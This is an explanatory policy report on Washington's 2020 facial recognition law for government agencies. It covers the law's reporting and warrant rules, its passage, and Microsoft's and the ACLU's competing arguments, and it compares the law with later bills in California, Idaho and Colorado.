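# Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law as a model for other states, and the criticism it drew

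## What Washington's facial recognition law requires and how it passed

Facial recognition software uses images of people's faces to identify them or to check that they are who they claim to be. On 31 March 2020, Governor Jay Inslee of Washington signed Senate Bill 6280 (SB 6280), the first state law of its kind in the country according to MRSC's *New Regulations for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a guide for the state's local governments. It took effect on 1 July 2021 and is now chapter 43.386 of the state code. The law applies to state and local agencies, including police, but does not apply to private companies. It allows agencies to use the technology under certain conditions, whereas San Francisco and Oakland had banned their own governments from using it. Microsoft, which had lobbied for the law, called it a model. Civil liberties groups thought it was weak and wanted either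 a ban with no end date or a moratorium that would last for a set time or until certain conditions were met.

### How a face search works

According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), facial recognition software finds a face in a photograph or video frame, separates it from the rest of the scene and measures its landmarks, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the cheekbones. It turns those measurements into a numerical code called a facial template. To verify an identity, as at a passport check, the software compares the template with that of one known person. To identify a stranger, it looks for close matches in a gallery, the set of templates the agency stores. The search returns only possible matches. The software can pick the wrong person (a false positive) or miss someone who is in the gallery (a false negative). It works best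 when both pictures were taken in similar settings, so it works less well when a detective compares a frame from a dim shop camera with well-lit booking photos.

The law covers any "facial recognition service" that a state or local agency uses to identify, verify or persistently track people. It does not cover unlocking a phone with a face, or blurring faces in police footage before release if the process leaves no biometric data behind.

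### From notice of intent to first use

Most of the law concerns what an agency must publish before it starts. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, the codified text, an agency that wants to develop, buy or use a facial recognition service must first file a notice of intent, stating the purpose, with its "legislative authority". This is the city council for a city police department and the commission for a port. State agencies file with the Technology Services Board, following the instructions on the *Facial Recognition* page of WaTech, the state's technology agency. After filing, an agency can begin the next step without waiting for a vote.

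The agency must then write an accountability report. The report must name the system's vendor and version, describe what the system can do, including capabilities the agency does not plan to use, and explain which decisions the system will make or support. It must also state who may use the system and when, how long the agency will keep the data, and with whom it will share them. The agency must describe the likely effects on privacy, civil rights and marginalised communities, and the steps it will take to reduce them. It must also give the system's rate of false matches. If independently measured error rates exceed one percent, the agency must explain how it will address them, but it may keep using the system.

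Before finalising the report, the agency must open it to public comment, hold at least three community consultation meetings and "consider" the issues people raise. The law sets no length for the comment period. At least 90 days before the system goes into use, the agency must post the final report on its website and submit it to the legislative authority, which must also post it. The agency must update the report every two years. Before using the system for a new purpose, it must hold another round of public comment and consultation.

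The law also imposes duties on vendors through the agency. A vendor must disclose complaints or reports of bias. It must also provide a technical interface through which outsiders can test the system for accuracy and for unfair differences by race, skin tone, gender, age or disability. The law does not require anyone to run these tests. If independent testers do find a material difference, the vendor has 90 days to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce it, and the testers must give the vendor their method and data so that it can reproduce the result.

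Everyone who operates the system, or handles personal data from it, needs periodic training in its limits and in how to interpret its output. The law adds duties when results inform decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those in criminal justice, housing, employment and health care. The agency must first test the system in the conditions in which it will be used. It must also provide "meaningful human review" by at least one trained person with the authority to change the decision. If an agency has used facial recognition on a criminal defendant, it must tell the defendant in good time before trial. It must also keep records good enough for an audit.

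A city police department that wants to buy its first facial recognition system, to identify suspects from photographs, must complete all six steps listed in Washington State's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a set of official training slides. It files a notice with the city council, but the law doesn't require the council's approval at any stage. The law requires an accountability report before procurement as well as before use, so the department must already know which vendor and version it wants when it writes the report. It then takes comments, holds three meetings, publishes the final report and waits at least 90 days, on top of the time spent on drafting and meetings. It must also train its officers and test the system in working conditions. Once the system is running, the department keeps records and, two years later, updates the report.

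### When an agency needs a warrant

For three uses, publishing a report is not sufficient:

- **Ongoing surveillance** means following a specified person's movements through public places over time, either live or by searching stored footage.
- **Real-time or near real-time identification** has no definition in the law.
- **Persistent tracking** means following a person the agency has not identified, once it keeps the template for more than 48 hours or links the tracking to data that make the person identifiable.

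An agency may do these things only with a warrant, in "exigent circumstances" (an emergency, which the law also leaves undefined), or under a court order. The court order is available only to locate or identify a missing person or to identify a dead one. It is easier to get than a warrant. An officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant, and the court can agree without hearing from an opposing party. Each January, judges tell the state courts' administrator which surveillance warrants they granted or refused. Agencies that applied for warrants give their legislative authority a demographic summary of the people named in them.

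A detective whose department already has an accountability report covering this kind of search needs no warrant to compare a still photograph from last week's burglary with a gallery of mugshots. The law excludes a single recognition from "ongoing surveillance" if nobody then tries to follow the person. The real-time rule doesn't apply either, because the photograph is a week old, and she is not tracking anyone. She would need a warrant to run the same face through a week of stored street footage to see where the man went. A live camera is a harder case. In its *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020), the Security Industry Association, a trade group, says the real-time rule appears to cover even a single live recognition. That seems right on the wording, but the law doesn't define "near real-time", so it is unclear how old an image has to be before the rule stops applying.

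The final law has no serious-crime test, and its warrant rule covers only the three uses above, so the detective would not need a warrant. In the sponsor's press release on the day of signing, however, Washington Senate Democrats announced that the bill limited facial recognition to gathering evidence of a serious criminal offence, after a search warrant. That description resembles a passage in the January draft, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), but the passage applied the limit only to ongoing surveillance. The draft also contained an exception, absent from the final law, that let police record someone's political or religious activity if other law authorised it and they reasonably suspected a serious crime.

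The warrant section still opened with its 2020 wording in Counsel Stack's *Washington § 43.386.080*, a 2026 copy of the code.

### What the law forbids and whom it exempts

The law prohibits some uses even with a warrant. An agency may not apply facial recognition to people because of their religion, politics, race, immigration status or any other characteristic protected by law, or because they took part in a lawful event. It also may not use the technology to create a record of anyone exercising First Amendment rights. For example, police could not use facial recognition on photographs of a peaceful march to list who attended.

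Police face extra limits. They may not search with a sketch, or substantively alter an image in ways the vendor did not intend. A match may not be the sole basis for probable cause, the legal ground police need for an arrest or a search warrant. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) summarizes testimony from opponents of an earlier bill, including the state's sheriffs and police chiefs, that police already treat a match as a lead, much like an anonymous tip. If they were right, the rule wrote existing practice into law. The rule does not specify how much other evidence police must have.

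The law fully exempts the Department of Licensing, which searches its photographs for people who hold a licence under another name. It also exempts agencies that use a particular system under a federal regulation or order, or in partnership with a federal agency to carry out a congressional mandate, and agencies that help a federal agency verify travellers' identities at airports and seaports. Agencies using these federal exemptions must still report the use to their legislative authority.

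A system under contract on 1 July 2021 is exempt only from the section requiring a notice and an accountability report, and only until the agency renews or extends the contract. An agency with a long contract could therefore run its system for years without publishing a report. The warrant rule, the prohibitions, the training and the disclosure to defendants applied from the first day. The Security Industry Association describes the exemption more broadly than the law does, listing it among the cases in which an agency need not comply with the law's mandates at all.

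### How the bill passed

The legislature had tried to regulate facial recognition the year before, in a consumer privacy bill, SB 5376, that Microsoft supported. The Senate passed it 46–1 (GeekWire, 2019). A House committee then wrote a tougher version, which would have required companies to get consumers' consent and verify beforehand that accuracy did not vary by race, gender or age, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019). The next committee removed everything of substance to keep the bill alive during negotiations. The talks failed, and the bill missed the House's deadline of 17 April, according to Smith's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019).

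Two rival bills proposed a temporary halt to all government use. HB 1654, from 2019, began as a moratorium that would last until, among other things, the attorney general had reported on independent accuracy tests. One House committee replaced the moratorium with a duty to follow the state's existing biometric rules, and another cut the bill down to the rule about probable cause. LegiScan's *WA HB1654* shows that the bill died in the House Rules Committee, but that rule survives in SB 6280 almost word for word. Representative Debra Entenman introduced the second bill, HB 2856, in January 2020. It would have halted use by agencies and in businesses open to the public until 1 July 2023. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020) shows that all nine members of the House technology committee, including Republicans, signed the report recommending it. The bill went to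 the Rules Committee in February and got no further.

That left SB 6280, whose sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked at Microsoft. The Senate passed it 30–18. On 6 March the House passed a much stricter version, 63–33. The bill then changed twice more in under a week.

| | Senate draft, January | House version, 6 March | First conference report | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's role | None | Approves notice and report | Receives both | Receives both |
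| Warrant needed for | Ongoing surveillance | Nearly every search | Nearly every search | Ongoing surveillance, real-time identification, persistent tracking |
| Individuals can sue | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for businesses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems already in use | Report required | Must stop until compliant | No report until contract renewal | No report until contract renewal |
| Annual report on use | Yes | Yes | No | No |

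The House amendment, in the Washington State Legislature's text, gave people a limited right to sue agencies (a "private right of action"). People whom an agency had unlawfully subjected to facial recognition could ask a court to make the agency stop or comply, and could recover their legal fees but not damages. People suing a business could claim at least $7,500 per violation. The Association of Washington Cities urged cities to lobby legislators to remove the provision in *House passes amended facial recognition bill with private right of action added* (2020). The Senate refused the House's changes, and the bill went to a conference committee of both chambers.

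The committee's first version, the Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 6280* (2020), dropped the right to sue and the council's vote. It kept a warrant rule so broad that a detective would have needed a judge's permission, or an emergency, just to make a facial template from a photograph. The Senate rejected it on 12 March, the last day of the session. A second version, introduced the same day, dropped the warrant rule and the rules for businesses, and delayed the start to July 2021. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), it passed the House 53–43 and the Senate 27–21. The enacted text specifies no penalty for an agency that violates it.

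Entenman, who had wanted the moratorium, called the result "a sensible compromise" in Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. In the same announcement, Zack Hudgins, who chaired the House technology committee, conceded that the bill was not perfect and looked forward to working on improvements with the task force it created. The task force was to have 21 members, eight of them from groups representing communities that had historically been surveilled. It was to report by September 2021 on the technology's accuracy, its threats to civil liberties and whether the state's laws were adequate.

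Inslee vetoed the task force when he signed the rest of the bill. In his veto message, printed with the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020), he called the task force's purpose "very important" but said the budget contained no money for it. He suggested that legislators ask the Ruckelshaus Center, a policy centre run by the state's two largest universities, for a preliminary assessment that might inform a task force in a later session.

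## Microsoft's case for the law and the case against it

On the day Inslee signed the bill, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it "an early and important model" for regulating facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington had opposed the bill and continued to call for a moratorium. The state's sheriffs and police chiefs had also opposed the bill because they thought it restricted them too much.

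### Microsoft's argument

Smith first argued that a company that turns down a sale because it thinks the use is dangerous can lose the contract to a less careful rival. He called this a "race to the bottom" in Microsoft's *Facial recognition: It's time for action* (2018), and his remedy was a legal minimum that everyone must meet. In Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, posted the day the law was signed, he presented Washington's law as the first to permit the technology while controlling its risks.

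The argument supports having a common rule, but not any particular one. A ban would also stop companies from undercutting each other, since none could sell to the government. To justify preferring regulated use, Smith needed to show that a ban would prevent beneficial uses, and he pointed to searches for missing people, including abducted children. In 2018 he had written that police in New Delhi used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children in four days, but he gave no error rate for that trial.

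Smith also expected the law to improve the software. He cited research showing that some products made more errors on some demographic groups than on others. He argued that customers don't want flawed products but can't tell which ones are flawed unless outsiders can test them. The law makes vendors open their systems to testing, and agencies can then avoid the ones that do badly. This depends on someone running and publishing the tests and on agencies acting on the results, but the law doesn't require anyone to run them, and agencies can still buy products that do badly. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to welcome tests. By Smith's account, a federal evaluation in November 2018 had consistently ranked its algorithms at or near the top for accuracy among the 127 tested.

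His last argument was that debates over whether to ban facial recognition had ended in deadlock, including one in Washington in 2019, while legislators got further when they also asked how agencies should use it. He wrote that they could pass a law now and improve it later. He did not mention that Microsoft had taken a side in the 2019 debate.

### Microsoft's lobbying and its halt on police sales

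Smith first called for regulation in July 2018, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology*. He argued that it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. He wanted Congress to appoint an expert commission, and he listed questions for legislators, including whether public authorities' systems should meet a minimum level of accuracy and whether people who believe a system has misidentified them should have legal rights.

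In December 2018, Microsoft president Brad Smith called on governments to start passing facial recognition laws in 2019. He proposed outside testing, "meaningful human review" of high-stakes decisions, and a requirement that police have a court order or an emergency before carrying out ongoing surveillance of specified people. Washington's law included all three, some in nearly the same words. Neither his proposals nor the law set a minimum accuracy or gave people a right to sue.

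In 2019 Microsoft lobbied against HB 1654, the first of the two moratorium bills. The ACLU had drafted it, according to Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate*, which summarises reporting by Wired. A Microsoft lawyer told legislators that the bill would block beneficial uses, and a representative of the sheriffs and police chiefs agreed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini asked Smith about a moratorium on police use, and he declined to support one.

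HB 1654 would have imposed a moratorium on agencies' use of facial recognition until independent tests showed the software was equally accurate across skin colours, genders and ages. Microsoft also wanted independent tests, so the disagreement was over whether agencies should wait for the results. SB 6280 lets them use a system while outsiders test it, or even if nobody does. Opponents told a House committee in 2020 that this amounted to experimenting on marginalised communities, who would suffer most from the errors, according to the Washington State Legislature's summary of the hearing.

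Critics also wanted Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments. A coalition letter published by the ACLU contrasted the company with Google, which had said in December 2018 that it would not sell a facial recognition surveillance product until the dangers were addressed. Microsoft partly met this demand on 11 June 2020, about ten weeks after the Washington law was signed, when Smith announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He added that it did not currently supply any, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the pledge affected only possible future sales. IBM and Amazon had already taken similar steps (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020).

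Microsoft has since written the halt into its terms of service. In May 2024 it specified that US police could not use its Azure OpenAI Service for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services forbids facial recognition "by or for" any state or local police department in the United States. It also forbids police anywhere in the world from using live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to try to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

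Another clause in the code forbids every customer from using the product for ongoing surveillance, real-time or near real-time identification, or persistent tracking without the person's consent. Washington's law allows the same three uses with a warrant. Microsoft's terms are therefore stricter than the law it recommended to others, and a Washington police department could meet every condition in the law and still be unable to use Microsoft's product. This is consistent with Smith's view that a minimum standard has to bind everyone, which one state's law cannot do. But it also means that Microsoft did not think the Washington law was enough to make sales to the state's police acceptable.

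### The ACLU's objections

After the governor's veto, the ACLU of Washington objected first that the law contained no moratorium. It wanted a temporary ban so that the communities most affected, rather than vendors and police, could decide whether agencies should use the technology at all. On the day of signing, the ACLU of Washington (2020) also protested against the veto of a task force that would at least have given those communities seats.

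The ACLU also argued that accountability reports "do not provide any actual accountability", because nobody has to approve them. The final law did drop the approval vote that the House had wanted. The ACLU added that nothing would happen to an agency that ignored the law, and the text does lack a penalty. Smith's post gives a partial answer, that police must tell defendants when they have used facial recognition, so defendants can challenge a flawed or unlawful search. That protects only people facing criminal charges, and only if the police make the disclosure.

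The ACLU was less accurate when it said that agencies could use facial recognition while writing the report. For a new system, the report has to come first. The ACLU's statement is true of systems covered by the exemption for existing contracts. It may also describe an earlier draft of the bill, since a House committee specified that the report must come before an agency develops, buys or uses a system.

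#### Human review

The law lets agencies use facial recognition in decisions about housing, health care, jobs, food and water, as long as the decisions get meaningful human review. The ACLU thought this was a poor safeguard because of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's output instead of using their own judgement. Suppose a benefits office's software reports that an applicant's face matches someone who already receives payments under another name. If a trained official with the power to overrule the software trusts the match and approves the refusal in a few seconds, she does not seem to have broken the law.

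Smith wrote that where a match might lead to a denial of service, "a human must verify the individual's identity". But the law's definition requires only "review or oversight" by trained people who can overrule the result. They don't have to compare the faces themselves, ask for other identification or record their reasons. The ACLU's quotation of the definition leaves out the words that require training.

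Researchers who spoke to Quartz agreed that the wording was weak. Jameson Spivack, of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, said the law would be more useful if reviewers had to follow guidelines, such as ones based on an expert working group's standards for comparing facial images. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human review of automated decisions at the University of Texas at Austin, said that oversight alone is no guarantee, and that much depends on reviewers' training and how long they have for each case. She also made a more basic objection, that a face is often an unjustified basis for the decision. Smith had conceded in 2018 that human reviewers make errors and have biases. Neither his post on the law nor the ACLU's statement gives figures on how often reviewers catch a false match.

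#### Crowds and warrants

The ACLU's remaining objection was that the law requires a warrant or court order for only three uses, so agencies could scan crowds at stadiums, places of worship and street corners "without any restrictions". The ACLU is right that most searches need no warrant, but "without any restrictions" is an overstatement. The law's real-time rule covers identifying people in a live crowd, and its prohibitions on religious targeting and on recording protected activity also apply.

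The objection is strongest for stored footage. Police could take last Saturday's video from a street corner and compare every face in it with a gallery of mugshots, looking for burglary suspects. They would need an accountability report that covered this use, but they would not need a judge's approval as long as they did not go on to track anyone. Most of the people whose faces they searched would not be suspected of anything.

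In its reply to Smith's 2018 proposals, the ACLU of Washington (2018) warned that rules about following specified individuals would not cover general surveillance of the public. The January 2020 draft had that weakness, and the final law partly corrected it by adding real-time identification to the warrant rule.

The two sides also disagreed about emergencies. Smith called "exigent circumstances" a high and well-developed threshold in state law. The ACLU expected police to abuse any emergency exception, saying they had often ignored similar limits on surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it named no particular cases.

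### Why the critics preferred bans

Civil rights activists said Washington's law did too little for marginalised groups and wanted a ban, as San Francisco and Oakland had, according to The Star's *Washington State signs facial recognition curbs into law; critics want ban*. Much of their case applied even to software that made no mistakes. The ACLU quoted academics who had described perfectly accurate face surveillance as "the perfect tool for oppression". Besides the risk that errors lead police to the wrong person, police can use an accurate system to learn where anyone has been and whom they met, and the system becomes harder to avoid as it improves. If that is the main danger, the outside testing central to Microsoft's case makes the problem worse by improving the product.

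In its 2018 reply, the ACLU gave historical reasons to expect governments to misuse such a system. It cited the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and a years-long surveillance programme targeting Muslims in New York City that it said found no terrorists. It also said that facial recognition at Washington's own Department of Licensing had helped the federal government target immigrants for deportation. The 2020 law exempts that department's system. The ACLU argued that equal error rates would not have prevented any of this, because police would still point the technology at communities they already watched too closely. One opponent at the House hearing compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses but is otherwise extremely dangerous.

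This argument supports a permanent ban better than the moratorium the ACLU sought in Washington, because technology that passed HB 1654's accuracy tests would still pose the danger of accurate surveillance. The ACLU was more consistent when it argued that affected communities should decide whether to allow facial recognition, and that they might decide never to allow it.

Bans also prevent the uses that Smith described, and they don't undo searches that police have already made. Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases involving its past use were still in the courts in September 2026, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026).

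Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides compared the law with different alternatives. Senator Joe Nguyen, the sponsor, compared it with having no rules. Agencies were already using the technology "without much concern for the moral implications", he said in Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020). His concern had some basis, because the state's existing biometric law required state agencies to get people's consent but excluded information derived from photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier. The ACLU compared the law with a ban, and feared that weak rules would make it legitimate for agencies to build more surveillance systems. Through a public records request in 2018, it had found that dozens of Washington police agencies had access to some form of facial recognition. Nguyen could cite that finding as a reason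 to regulate quickly, but the ACLU took it as a reason to stop sales before the technology spread too far for a real debate.

### Why the police objected

The Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs had sided with Microsoft against the 2019 moratorium, but it testified against SB 6280 in both chambers. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists two objections that seem to be at least partly the association's, although the report does not attribute arguments to speakers. One was that the reporting requirements would deter agencies from using certain technology, and the other concerned the search warrant provisions. At the House hearing, an opponent said the bill restricted officers' ability to enforce public safety laws.

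According to the same passage of House testimony, police should not use facial recognition without reasonable suspicion of a crime or treat a match alone as probable cause. The final law includes the rule about probable cause but no general requirement of suspicion before a search. If the police association gave this testimony, it was willing to accept a suspicion requirement that the law left out.

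The reporting objection has some substance, because a small department would have to go through the whole reporting process for a tool it might need only occasionally. Supporters could reply that the law was partly meant to discourage casual purchases. Some critics say the law did too little and others that it went too far, and both could be right about different parts of it. Supporters might take comfort from criticism on both sides, as Smith did when he wrote that the law would draw both complaints, but it only shows where the law sits between its critics.

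### Was the law written for Microsoft?

Input criticized the law in an article titled *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law*. The employee was Nguyen, a Microsoft program manager whom GeekWire called the bill's architect. GeekWire also explained that Washington's legislature is part-time, so some members have full-time jobs elsewhere. Microsoft lobbied for the bill, and the final version did not regulate private companies' use of facial recognition. Spivack told Quartz that technology companies could steer the debate by acting before stricter proposals took hold.

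The bill's resemblance to Smith's 2018 proposals is better evidence of Microsoft's influence than Nguyen's job is. Microsoft had published the main ideas, and some of the wording, more than a year before the bill existed. Nguyen's job is weaker evidence because the bill changed a great deal after he introduced it, and because Entenman, who had wanted a moratorium, endorsed the result.

Opposition within the industry weakens the charge that the law favoured all of it. Motorola Solutions testified against the bill in the Senate, and the Security Industry Association opposed it in the House. One objection at the House hearing was that the testing rule disadvantaged small developers, because most of them did not make their software publicly available. They wanted federal testing to count instead. A large company that already offered its software online and had done well in federal tests would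 find the rule easier to meet.

Microsoft had supported rules for businesses, which SB 6280 lacks. In January 2020 it backed a companion privacy bill that would have required companies to post notices where they used facial recognition and, by default, get people's permission before adding them to a database. The state attorney general could have sought up to $7,500 per violation. That bill did not pass, but Microsoft still promoted SB 6280 as a model.

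Nguyen defended the bill by saying that testing in Washington would expose problems that vendors could then fix for all Americans, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. Microsoft said that dozens of companies, privacy experts, advocacy groups and legislators had been able to comment on early drafts, and Smith's post thanked Nguyen and openly identified him as a Microsoft employee. Disclosure and consultation are reasonable answers to a charge of secrecy, but they don't address the ACLU's complaint that people who wanted a moratorium could comment on the rules without being able to stop agencies from using the technology.

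### What each side expected to happen

Some of this dispute is about values, and evidence cannot settle whether accurate surveillance is too dangerous for any government to have. But both sides also made predictions. Smith's legal minimum could prevent a race to the bottom only if other governments adopted similar rules, and Microsoft was already lobbying for them in other states. His claims about transparency and accountability assumed that agencies would publish their reports, train their staff and get warrants. The ACLU expected that agencies could ignore those duties without consequences. Judging these predictions requires knowing whether other governments followed Washington and whether Washington's agencies obeyed the law.

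## Which other governments copied or rejected the law

Other governments could follow Washington by copying the law's wording, writing their own law to allow regulated use of facial recognition, or borrowing single rules, such as the one that a match alone cannot establish probable cause. In 2020, legislators in four states introduced bills that copied Washington's wording, but none became law. Colorado passed a close adaptation in 2022. Several other states chose different and often stricter rules, and Washington's largest county banned its own agencies from using the technology.

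### The copied bills of 2020

The four bills were in California, Idaho, Maryland and South Dakota. Some sections matched the Washington bill word for word, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Quartz found nearly identical wording on human review in all four and reported that Microsoft had lobbied for them. The company had sent lobbyists to state capitals across the country to argue for regulation instead of bans.

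Britt Raybould, a Republican state legislator in Idaho, said she asked Microsoft for a draft of the Washington bill and used it as her starting point. Hawaii's ACLU chapter said a Microsoft lobbyist was circulating a draft there in late 2019, before Senator Nguyen introduced the bill in Washington. Hawaii's legislators considered a moratorium instead.

Idaho's bill appeared on 11 February 2020 and California's three days later, while Washington's legislators were still rewriting SB 6280, the bill that became its law. These copies are good evidence of how widely Microsoft promoted its proposal, but they don't show that legislators elsewhere had watched the law work and liked the results.

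The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 492* (2020) used Washington's definition of meaningful human review and required an accountability report 90 days before use. It also regulated companies. A shop would have needed a customer's consent before adding her face to a gallery, unless it reasonably suspected her of a crime such as shoplifting. The attorney general could have sought up to $2,500 for each violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one, and individuals could not have sued. These penalties applied to "controllers" and "processors" of personal data, which the bill defined to exclude government agencies, so the state could not have fined a police department for breaking the rules.

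Idaho's bill went to a House committee the day after its introduction, and LegiScan's *ID H0492* (2020) lists no later action. The Maryland and South Dakota bills had also not advanced when Inslee signed Washington's.

### California's stricter version

California's bill, AB 2261, started from the same template, but its author, Assemblymember Ed Chau, made it much tougher. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2261* (2020), an analysis for a May hearing, describes the bill with Chau's proposed amendments. One amendment added agencies to the definitions of "controller" and "processor", so the attorney general could have sought the same penalties against a police department as against a company. The bill would also have required agencies to publish a yearly report on their use of facial recognition, including any known violations of their own rules. From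 2023, the state auditor would have checked agencies' compliance at least every two years.

Chau's bill also defined the emergency exception, which Washington's law leaves undefined. The bill would have let an agency begin ongoing surveillance without a warrant only if someone faced imminent danger of death or serious injury. The agency would have needed written approval from its director or a designee, and a warrant within 48 hours. If a judge issued a warrant, the officer would have had to notify the person tracked within ten days after the surveillance period ended.

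The committee's analysis criticised the human-review wording that California had taken from the template, saying the definition made the reviewer "more or less a rubber stamp". Chau's amendment required the reviewer to make the decision rather than only check the software's decision. The bill also let cities keep their own bans.

California's AB 2261 addressed two of the ACLU's main complaints about Washington's law, the lack of penalties and the weak human review. Civil liberties groups still opposed the bill, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on 3 June 2020, which ended its progress. The opposition suggests that many critics objected to any law authorising facial recognition, however strict, although they may also have objected because the bill gave individuals no right to sue. The committee's decision doesn't show how much the opposition influenced it.

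In 2024 California considered a bill with a single rule that Washington already had. AB 1814, which also failed, would have stopped police from using a facial recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest or a search.

### Colorado's adaptation

Colorado's legislature passed SB 22-113 in May 2022, by 53–12 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 8 June and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022).

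Much of Colorado's act copies Washington's law with small changes. Washington defines a facial recognition service as technology that analyses facial features and "is used by a state or local government agency for" identifying, verifying or persistently tracking people, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2020). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 22-113* replaces the quoted words with "to facilitate" and otherwise keeps the sentence. Colorado agencies must file a notice of intent and write an accountability report on the same subjects as in Washington, with the same public meetings, waiting period and updates. Neither state requires the city council's approval.

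Some of the differences make Colorado's act stricter, but more of them make it weaker:

| | Washington | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Systems already in use | No report until contract renewal | Report required |
| Driver licensing department | Exempt | No specific exemption |
| Live identification | Warrant, emergency, or court order for a missing or dead person | Warrant, probable cause, need to develop leads, or court order for a missing or dead person |
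| Following a named person through stored video | Warrant, emergency, or court order for a missing person | No such condition |
| Ban on targeting people by race, religion or politics | All agencies | Police only |
| Searching with a sketch | Forbidden to police | Not mentioned |
| Testing rules | Apply to every vendor | Waived for vendors in a federal testing programme |
| Penalty for violations | None | None |

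The waiver in the table affects the part of the law that Smith had emphasised most. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, runs a continuing test of facial recognition software. If a vendor takes part, Colorado doesn't require it to open its system to outside testers, and the agency using the system doesn't have to test it in working conditions. The act doesn't require a particular score on the federal test. Opponents of Washington's bill had asked for federal testing to count in place of the state's rule, and Colorado adopted something close to that.

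#### A week of stored video

Colorado defines ongoing surveillance as tracking a specified person "in real time", which excludes following a burglary suspect through a week of recorded street footage. In Washington, that search counts as ongoing surveillance, and a detective would need a warrant unless there was an emergency.

It might still count as persistent tracking, which covers people whom the police have not identified. The detective meets the definition if she keeps the burglar's facial template for more than 48 hours without knowing who he is. The act therefore restricts her more when she is following a stranger than when she is following someone she can name, which seems odd.

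But even for persistent tracking, Colorado doesn't require a warrant if police have probable cause or if the tracking is "necessary to develop leads in an investigation". Detectives could argue that it is necessary in almost any unsolved burglary. The same alternatives apply to live identification and ongoing surveillance, so this clause weakens the act far more than the narrower definition does. The ACLU of Colorado's *Colorado Tech and Privacy Legislation* (2025) omits the clause and makes the act sound stricter than it is, describing a ban on continuous real-time surveillance in public without a warrant.

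Colorado also left out Washington's emergency exception, and one case shows why that could matter. CPR News' *Colorado law enforcement welcomes speedy AI facial recognition technology along with rules* (2024) describes a police officer in Arvada, near Denver, who was trying to talk a woman down from a bridge. The name she had given him seemed to upset her when he used it. He ran a body camera photo of her through the department's software and got a 92 percent match with a booking photo under another name. Using that name seemed to help, and officers eventually pulled her to safety. Washington's emergency exception would have covered this search. Colorado's act doesn't define "near real-time identification", but if the search counted as that, it is hard to see which of the act's conditions it met, because the woman was neither missing nor suspected of a crime.

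#### Industry's opposition

The facial recognition industry opposed Colorado's bill, which complicates critics' charge that Washington's law suited the companies that sell the technology. The Security Industry Association testified against the Colorado bill in both chambers. Clearview AI, which searches a gallery of images taken from social media and other websites, testified against it in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB22-113* (2022). By contrast, the Colorado Information Sharing Consortium, which coordinates a statewide database of mugshots for police, asked senators for amendments in February and supported the bill by April.

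The House amended the bill on 3 May, after witnesses for both companies had testified, and a conference committee then changed it again. The witnesses were therefore opposing an earlier version, and some vendors may have preferred the final one. Clearview has also found a possible customer under the act, the police in Aurora, one of the state's largest cities. In 2025 they proposed using its product at an estimated cost of about $32,000 in the first year, rising to $67,000 in the third.

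#### The task force and the pause in schools

Colorado created a task force of the kind Inslee had vetoed in Washington. Its 15 members included representatives of police, prosecutors, a civil liberties group and disproportionately affected communities. The legislature asked it to report every year on the extent to which agencies were using facial recognition and should be allowed to use it.

By December 2023 the task force had met three times. Its first annual report, *Report of the Task Force for the Consideration of Facial Recognition Services* (2023), contained no findings, recommendations or legislative proposals. Two seats were vacant, including the one for the criminal defence bar.

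The Colorado Office of Information Technology receives notices and reports from state agencies. Its *Facial Recognition Services OIT Overview* (2023), a set of slides from that October, listed three problems: the online repositories for these documents had no funding, the role of the person who would look after them was undefined, and there was no coordination between state and local authorities. The act had appropriated $11,109, all of it for the legislature. Task force members were still discussing the same problems in February 2024, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Staff Summary of Meeting* (2024).

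The task force then turned to other subjects, and in March its members broadly agreed to consider covering artificial intelligence in general. A law that took effect in June renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force and enlarged it to 26 members, according to the law's fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) dealt with a separate state law on high-risk AI systems and made no recommendation on facial recognition. Colorado's experience suggests that Washington's task force might not have achieved much even with a budget, though it would have had a single deadline and more seats for the communities most affected.

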